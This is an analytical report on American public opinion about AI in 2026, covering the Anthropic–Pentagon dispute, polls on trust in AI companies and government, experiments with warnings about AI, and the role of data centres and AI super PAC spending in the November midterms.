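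On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In the latest assessment, published on 20 November, Morse expects the full court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small number to rely on.

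Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The contract was small for a company whose annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, so any loss that large must have come from other customers. By then the Pentagon had agreed to use models from eight other companies in its classified systems.

### What the public made of the dispute

Respondents to three polls early in the dispute favoured limits on military AI. ITIF commissioned the first, and the second is Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports the third, done for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

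| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February | 1,976 adults | Companies' right to restrict uses of their AI, or full access for the military | 53% right to restrict, 29% full access |
| ARI | 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force | 75% in favour |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Side with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |

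In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Most respondents were reacting to the pollster's description, and many must have held their opinions weakly. The interviews took place the day before Anthropic refused and two days before Hegseth announced the designation, so respondents were judging a threatened penalty. 47% called penalising the company government overreach, and 29% called it necessary. Among people aware of the dispute, the split was 50% to 35%.

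None of the three organisations had an obvious reason to want results that favoured the Pentagon. Change Research has mostly Democratic clients, ITIF is friendly to the technology industry, and ARI's president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. The polls are not fully independent of each other, however, because Morning Consult conducted two of them online.

ARI's question is the least informative about the dispute. ARI asked whether decisions to use lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" instead of being left entirely to AI. A supporter of the Pentagon's existing policy could easily agree, since that policy also requires human judgment. In ITIF's poll, 79% agreed with a stricter statement, that a human should "always make the final decision" before any use of lethal force. That requirement would rule out fully autonomous weapons, so the result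 is much better evidence that people support the first of Anthropic's limits.

Among both Democrats and Republicans, 81% supported the same stricter statement. The parties divided when asked about the dispute, and most sharply when the question named a politician. In the ITIF poll, 43% of Republicans said companies should be allowed to restrict the use of their AI. Change Research told voters that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse and that Hegseth thinks AI companies must support national defence without conditions. Only 14% of Republicans then sided with Anthropic and 62% with Hegseth, while Democrats chose Anthropic by 78% to 4%. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures contradict this. The two questions differed in other ways too, but naming Hegseth probably made the second partly a question about the administration.

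Change Research also asked, without naming a company, what should happen when a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Forty-two percent said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% would let the military use the technology anyway. Some Trump voters argued that a company that takes public money can't set conditions, and one compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to eat with their right hand.

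Public support for Anthropic's limits doesn't mean people trust AI companies. When ITIF's poll asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% chose the companies, the same share that chose the military. Some consumers did act on the dispute. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. But downloading a free app takes little conviction, and many people may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity about a company in the news.

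## Whom do people distrust, and why?

Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and two-thirds have little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. Much of this distrust is older than chatbots and extends to big companies and politicians in general. Lack of knowledge explains it poorly, and there is better evidence that it comes from a feeling of losing control. Warnings about AI also change some opinions, at least briefly, but the available experiments can't show how much each cause contributes to national opinion.

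### Companies, businesses and the government

The Quinnipiac University Poll, Gallup and Anthropic asked whom people trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares of people with little or no confidence.

| Whom, and to do what | Survey | Trust | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 24% | 74% |
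| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | Gallup and Bentley, May 2026 | 27% | – |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew, February 2026 | – | 59% |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | Pew, February 2026 | – | 67% |
| AI companies, to make decisions about AI | Anthropic, late 2025 | 15% | – |
| Federal government, to make decisions about AI | Anthropic, late 2025 | 20% | – |
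| Independent experts, to make decisions about AI | Anthropic, late 2025 | 43% | – |

Only 3% of adults told Quinnipiac that they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies were the least trusted institutions listed. Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself, though the survey's finding of high trust in independent experts helps its case for mandatory independent testing of advanced models.

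Trust in businesses that use AI fell only slightly in a year, from 31% to 27%, and remains higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, however, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Confidence in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on party. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. Democrats' distrust of companies rose much less, from 59% to 65%, so most of their new distrust of the government probably reflects their view of the Trump administration. Republicans' distrust of companies fell by seven points over the same period, so the national figure for companies was 59% in both years.

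### How much of the distrust is specific to AI?

Americans have little confidence in most large institutions. In a June 2026 poll, Gallup (2026) found that 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 17% for big business, 27% for the presidency and 9% for Congress. Confidence in small business was much higher, at 67%.

Another 38% had "some" confidence in large technology companies, bringing the total to 58%, compared with the 24% who had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two polls used different scales, and one asked about companies while the other asked about leaders, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that AI leaders are less trusted than the technology industry as a whole. Gallup found hardly more trust in ordinary businesses' use of AI than in AI leaders, so the distrust isn't limited to a few famous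 executives.

Science has a much better reputation. In a Pew survey from October 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's interest. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested whether people trust AI less than other science. In spring 2024, 1,491 members of a randomly recruited panel were given short news extracts. Some read about AI advances in language, medicine and dating, and others read about non-AI advances in the same fields.

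People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine, where the AI extract described software that detects cervical cancer, and largest in dating, where it described relationships with chatbots. People therefore have some extra distrust of AI itself, but how much depends on the example. Many people may dislike the idea of a chatbot as a romantic partner however well it works.

### Are people afraid because they don't understand AI?

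In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, people who said they knew the most about AI were the most likely to be very concerned. This is evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Expect more harm than good in daily life | Say AI's leaders don't represent their interests | Don't know enough to judge AI's leaders |
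|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 44% | 54% | 64% | 27% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 53% | 55% | 36% |
| Just some | 35% | 37% | 55% | 43% | 50% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 12% | 61% | 29% | 69% |

The 19-point gap in strong concern is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only about 200 to 270 people in the top and bottom groups. But people who feel well informed are also far more excited about AI than those who know hardly anything, and slightly less likely to expect more harm than good. Knowledge seems to go with both stronger concern and stronger excitement.

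Only 29% of the least knowledgeable said that AI's leaders don't represent their interests, mainly because most of this group didn't feel able to judge. Among people who gave an opinion, 97% of the least knowledgeable and 88% of the most knowledgeable said the leaders don't represent their interests.

The Rutgers quiz described earlier showed that self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of what people know. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge more directly in the United States, Germany and Italy, with rewards for correct answers. Only 24% of respondents knew that chatbots work by prediction, fewer than the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among the three options. Most respondents also expected AI to reduce jobs. These results show that ignorance and pessimism are both common, but not that one causes the other.

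*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites the best evidence for the knowledge explanation, a comparison in which American voters thought large-scale dangers to society were more likely and more serious than AI experts did. But people who choose to work on AI probably thought well of it to begin with. Evidence on education conflicts with the explanation for one major fear, since Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than people with no education beyond high school.

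*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year as they gained experience with AI. They reported becoming more dependent on it, while both their positive and negative attitudes weakened. Familiarity may reduce hope as well as fear, but such a small study is weak evidence about the whole country, where opinion hardened during the same period.

### Harms and risks that experts confirm

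Many critics of the industry think people have good reasons to distrust AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, argues that executives treat the backlash as a problem of "trust" that better messaging can solve, when people object to real problems such as data centres and low-quality AI-generated content. If this is right, distrust should be strongest among the people AI has harmed, and experts should share the public's main fears.

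Trust in businesses fell sharply among adults under 30, and the best evidence of lost job openings is for young office workers. People also distinguish between uses of AI. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for it. Small harms are common too, as 28% of adults told Quinnipiac that they had shared a video and later found out it was AI-generated.

Public fears match the evidence less closely on job losses, because most Americans expect them while unemployment is low and economists are divided. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 47% of adults said AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all. Many people therefore expect harm they have not experienced.

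Expert estimates give some support to fears of an AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The average was 16%, but half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or lower. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, so a 5% chance of such a catastrophe is enough to justify worry, though not to justify expecting the worst.

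### The argument over executives' warnings

In 2026 the AI industry's leaders argued publicly over who had frightened people. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in July that some AI leaders were scaring Americans with predictions of mass unemployment. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) reports that Huang thought the warnings had served their purpose and that it was time for a different conversation. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay on the benefits of AI and said it was "surprising" that the talk from many developers was "so filled with doom".

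In September, Huang went further, dismissing recent fears as a way for the cybersecurity industry to win business, Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Huang also told CBS News that predictions of human extinction within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific. He put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

Some critics outside the industry distrust the warnings for a different reason. Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning about AI's dangers can also advertise its power. Lennard argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

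Both sides of the industry have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it would lose sales if fear slowed their spending. A warning might make an AI company's product look powerful, but it also invites regulation. A commercial motive doesn't make a prediction false, and Huang's 0% is hard to reconcile with the researchers' estimates, since most AI researchers don't run companies. The public doesn't seem very distracted, despite Lennard's worry, since job losses and surveillance ranked above AI "going rogue" among its fears in Anthropic's survey.

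It is unclear whether the warnings caused the distrust. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks they reinforced public anxiety (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). If warnings were a main cause, pessimism should rise after them. Pessimism about jobs did grow in the months after Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment, but in 2017 most workers already expected job losses. Expectations of harm in daily life held steady between March and September 2026, despite prominent warnings during that time.

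It also seems odd that people would believe leaders they don't trust. Perhaps they doubt a company's promises but take its criticism of its own product seriously. To test this, an experiment would have to attribute the same warning to an AI executive for one group and to an independent scientist for another.

### What experiments with warnings have found

Researchers have tested several kinds of warning. The table compares results from Battiston and colleagues and Kestin and Soares with those of two other studies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. The other study is Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

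| Study | Participants | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 2,440 US adults, March 2024 | Experts expect AI that can replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, and support for government help hardly changed |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in three countries, late 2024 | A fictitious politician's pessimistic statement about AI and jobs | Demand for government action rose by 6.7 points |
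| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans recruited online, January to May 2026 | Three articles about severe risks from AI | Views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing worsened, but views on AI replacing human work did not change |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event, March 2026 | A talk and discussion about human extinction | The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

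Warnings about jobs seem to have the least effect on what people expect, probably because most people already expect job losses. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date worked best because it was more believable than an imminent one. In Battiston's experiment, the pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, so some of the increase in demand for action may be a response to that promise. An optimistic statement lowered that demand by only 2.6 points. Each message had more effect on people who started with the opposite view, so the messages tended to bring opinions closer together.

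Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. For AI's effect on society, the results were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. But the researchers compared these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones. Some may have guessed what the study was about and answered accordingly.

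Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either in humanlike terms (such as how models "think") or in plain technical ones. The wording made little or no difference. The experiment therefore gives little support to critics who blame public fears on humanlike descriptions of AI, although years of such language might have an effect that one reading session doesn't.

The Harvard result comes from an unusual audience, because people chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. Even so, 61% didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Newcomers and experts had given similar estimates before the talk, so the newcomers were easier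 to persuade but had not started out more afraid.

All four studies measured opinions soon after the warning. They don't show whether the changes last, or whether hearing the same warning for months has more effect than hearing it once.

### Disappointment with social media

Persily also traces distrust of AI to older frustrations with technology companies, especially social media platforms. If so, distrust should have begun before chatbots and affected internet companies most, and Gallup's figures support both predictions. In 2021, 35% of Americans viewed the internet industry positively and 40% negatively. The Washington Times (2022) reported that ratings of the computer and internet industries had fallen more than any others since 2017, and that much of the fall came before the pandemic.

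Confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 20% in 2026 (Saline Journal quotes the 2022 figure, and the others are from Gallup). Half of that decline had happened months before ChatGPT's release. But 59% of respondents viewed the computer industry positively in 2025, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, in which the federal government was the worst-rated of 25 sectors.

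Social media probably made people quick to distrust AI companies, especially since Google and Meta are major companies in both industries. But experience with social media can't easily explain why trust among young adults fell by ten points in the latest year. The published figures also don't show whether the people who feel let down by social media are the same people who distrust AI.

### The feeling of losing control

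Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing. If that feeling is behind distrust of AI, people with the least economic security should be the most pessimistic about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 60% of people in households with incomes below $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households above $200,000. Blue-collar workers were also more pessimistic than white-collar workers, by 59% to 50%. Only 5% of all adults thought the people leading AI development represented their interests.

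Experiments also support this explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people read about officials using AI for routine tasks. Descriptions of the benefits modestly raised trust in government but still left people feeling less in control. Descriptions of risks, such as the government becoming dependent on AI or citizens being unable to challenge its decisions, lowered trust and greatly increased the sense of lost control. Promoting AI's efficiency may therefore do little to reassure people who mainly want to know who is in charge.

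Quinnipiac found a similar preference when it asked people to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human. A researcher at the university took this as a sign of distrust, but even people who trust the tool could sensibly want both, because a second check could catch some of its mistakes.

Fear of AI can also reduce trust in government, so fear and distrust may each cause the other. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people in Britain and the United States that AI replaces jobs and others that it creates them. Those told that AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI. The researchers argue that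 telling people AI's future isn't settled could counteract the effect (University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*).

### News coverage and paid campaigns

Some supporters of AI attribute public distrust to frightening news stories and well-funded campaigns for stricter rules. If they are right, opinion should worsen after heavy negative coverage, and people who follow the news closely should be the most worried. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, articles changed some opinions within an hour. Opposition to Flock's cameras also grew during a month of stories about police misuse, but those stories reported real events, so it is hard to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the misuse itself.

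Campaign money also flows in the other direction. Leading the Future, a political network that promotes AI development, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Americans' views of AI did not improve over the following year. This suggests that money alone can't easily buy goodwill, although the network spent more on candidates than on AI's image. A better test would compare opinion in places that received many advertisements about AI with opinion in similar places that received few.

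News coverage may also explain part of the link between knowledge and concern. People who say they know a great deal about AI have probably read more news about it, including more bad news, so the 50% who are very concerned may be reacting to that coverage as much as to the technology.

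## Did concern about AI change votes in 2026?

On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta. Yet when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what drove their vote, only 1% chose AI, which put it last on the list, Mills reports. Both results are believable, because most Americans don't want a data centre near them but few choose a member of Congress for that reason. The issue may have helped some Democrats in a year when Republicans lost heavily, though there is little evidence that it decided any one race.

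### Opinion and salience

An issue can have low salience, meaning little weight in a person's vote, even when that person has a strong opinion about it. Someone may firmly oppose a data centre at the end of their road and still vote for a senator who supports it, because they care more about taxes or abortion. A ballot measure on the data centre lets even voters who hardly care about it vote against it without giving up anything else.

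Estimates of the share of voters who cared about AI range from 1% to 57%. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects most of the figures in the table. The October NBC News figure appears in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Survey | What people said about data centres or AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
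| AP Voter Poll | Crucial to their vote | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions influenced their vote a lot or somewhat | 57% |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions influenced their vote | 33% |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |

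The two TrueDot figures in the middle come from an experiment. The firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Adding the yes-or-no question cut the share reporting an influence from 57% to 33%. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance could explain a gap of about 4 points but not one of 24. Many people will evidently say an issue influenced their vote unless they are first given an easy way to say it didn't.

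OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would presumably welcome a low figure, but NBC's October poll also found 3%. The two large Election Day surveys had similar results too. In the NBC exit poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial, close to the one in four in the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

The 56% figure is modest compared with those for other issues in the NBC exit poll, where people could call any number of issues important. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%.

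Concern about AI can influence someone's vote without changing which candidate they choose. Many voters who were angry about data centres were Democrats who would have voted for a Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

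### What the towns voted on

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them. Five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans, some covering only large sites. Three towns in Maine adopted a six-month moratorium. Most of the others set conditions, such as a public vote before a large project can go ahead.

Voters also rejected 13 proposals that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Seven were advisory, and four would have upheld the rezoning of about 546 acres of rural land in Wilmington, Ohio, for data centres. Wilmington's council had approved the rezoning in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning.

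Lundry, who ran a live tracker of the results, counts 47 measures instead of 41, partly because the tracker includes more votes in Maine. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Its average share depended on the type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-break condition for very large data centres | 1 | 87% |
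| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data centre they can picture but are more evenly divided on whether to approve a procedure. That is probably right, but general rules also affect other kinds of development, so some people who dislike data centres may have opposed the rules to avoid extra red tape.

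The one exception is Harwood, North Dakota, which voted on whether large industrial projects should need an outside review and a public hearing. About three-quarters of the 430 voters said no, according to Lundry. This is weak evidence that the town wants a data centre, because the measure didn't mention data centres and only about 320 people voted against it.

### Do these towns represent the country?

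The 41 contests took place in only ten states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The votes in Lundry's larger count amount to less than 0.3% of a normal midterm turnout. Towns usually vote on data centres after a developer has shown interest or residents have organised against one, so the towns that voted are not a random sample.

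Still, these towns don't look unusually hostile to data centres. In the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters nationwide opposed having one in their community, slightly more than the 73% who voted for restrictions where these were on the ballot. Opposition was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily sees little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

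State polls from earlier in the year found less opposition. In August, six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania opposed building AI data centres in the United States, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that opponents led by 51% to 30% in South Dakota and by 47% to 24% in California. Opposition may have grown by November, because opinion was moving fast. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found that support for building data centres across the country fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%.

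People also object more to a data centre nearby than to data centres in general. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports an August survey in which a smaller majority (51%) called new data centres bad for the country and 20% called them good. The local results are therefore a good guide to what other towns would do, but a poorer one to whether Americans want a national ban. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, warned against reading some of the local opposition as a national mandate, because parts of the country want the investment.

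Some of this opposition is weakly held. The Rainey Center, a policy organisation, found that support for data centres rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern ones recycle water. Support can also fall easily. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 37% of respondents supported a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

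### Is opposition to data centres opposition to AI?

Most opposition to AI data centres seems to be about the buildings rather than AI itself. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Among those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so the results don't show how many people objected to AI itself.

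When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. If those figures are roughly right, AI is the main worry about data centres for about one voter in seven. OpenAI's sponsorship is a reason for some caution, since the company would prefer people to worry about power bills rather than its products.

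In April 2026, Change Research tested how the wording of its question affected opposition to data centres. When told that data centres power technologies such as AI, 55% of respondents opposed building them nationally, compared with 51% when told only that they store and process data. The four-point difference is small, but many people probably already knew what the new data centres were for.

Supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement show a clearer contrast between support for AI development and support for data centres near their homes. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

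Money, too, is only part of the explanation. A Harvard poll described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that support depended most on whether people thought a data centre would make their community a better or worse place to live. That judgement can cover noise, traffic, jobs and appearance.

Some people resent having no say. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said their vote was affected by a feeling that "politicians aren't listening", more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves. In an August opt-in poll reported by the Highland County Press, half of the voters wanted local governments to have the most power over data centres, and 7% wanted the companies to have it.

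The best evidence that AI matters comes from focus groups. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard participants call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the facilities would expand surveillance or let companies collect more of their data. When told that data centres also run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, participants replied that those services already worked fine. People express the same fears about jobs and surveillance when they discuss AI elsewhere. Focus groups can't show how common such feelings are, but Persily also thinks that wider anxiety about AI affects how people see the facilities.

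About eight in ten of the youngest likely voters in Pennsylvania opposed data centres, compared with six in ten overall, even though young people are less likely to own a home or pay a large power bill. This suggests they have other reasons, which could be AI, the climate or both. Many opponents of data centres are wary of AI, but a vote against a local site is poor evidence that a person wants AI itself to stop.

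### Republicans lost for many reasons

Some commentators read the congressional results as a vote against data centres too. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, concluded that people hate data centres, and Reason's headline called the vote a data centre election. But Republicans had so many other problems that it is hard to attribute the results to data centres.

YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026) surveyed 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October. It found that 60% disapproved of Trump's performance, 46% called the economy poor, and voters preferred Democrats for the House by 53% to 44%. According to Yglesias's *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (2026), the country turned out to be about four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Democrats had also gained a net 262 state legislative seats by 5 November, many of them in contests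 where federal AI policy can hardly have come up.

That background weakens the most striking statistic about the election, that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were AI boosters. The figure comes from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which used a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Newsweek concludes that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose.

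The number of boosters among the losers means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If that share were 87%, one would expect 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. Newsweek gives only averages, which on data centres were 3.64 for Republicans in Congress and 1.97 for Democrats. The typical Republican therefore leaned towards the booster side, but many different shares could produce that average. The table shows how often at least 13 of 15 losers would be boosters if the losers were drawn at random from the party.

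| Share of boosters among House Republicans | Chance of 13 or more among 15 losers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

Newsweek's result would be surprising if 60% of House Republicans were boosters, but not if 80% were. Defeated members mostly represent competitive districts, so the fair comparison is with Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts, and the count leaves them out.

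### What the AI industry's money achieved

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Besides Greg Brockman, Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks support candidates from both parties. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

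The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, the position Leading the Future disliked.

Success rates make these groups look more effective than they are. On election night, *Election results*, White's tracker of AI and cryptocurrency money, showed that the two industries had got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent in primaries. Many of the candidates were near-certain winners. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which buys goodwill and improves the groups' record at little risk.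 Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The AI and crypto groups did much worse in competitive races. In the twelve called by the next morning, the side they backed lost nine, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns. This result, too, is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because more than $64 million of that spending, about 86%, was crypto money in a single race, the Ohio Senate election.

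Political spending on AI was no more effective when it came from people who want stricter rules. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans supported by either network lost their close races. In Alabama, Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans. In Colorado, the same network spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who also lost. A candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than which side of the AI industry spent money on the race.

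In October, before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### South Carolina and Ohio

The South Carolina Senate race is the strongest evidence that ties to AI lost a candidate a seat. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won in one of the biggest surprises of election night.

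Even these ads combined data centres with two other Republican weaknesses, portraying Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about a data centre than about people's living costs. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, although AI groups spent only $81,000 there. Evidently, Democrats could win an upset on that scale without a large sum of AI money to campaign against.

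In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Republicans took the attack seriously. The party's Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a memo, and Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it didn't pass. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

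Brown won by about five points. For data centres to have decided the race, about 2.5% of voters would have had to switch from Husted because of them, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. Nationally, only about 3% called data centres their most important issue, and many of them were surely Democrats already. The share was probably higher in Ohio, and the issue could also have moved people who ranked it second or third, so it is possible but unlikely that data centres decided the race.

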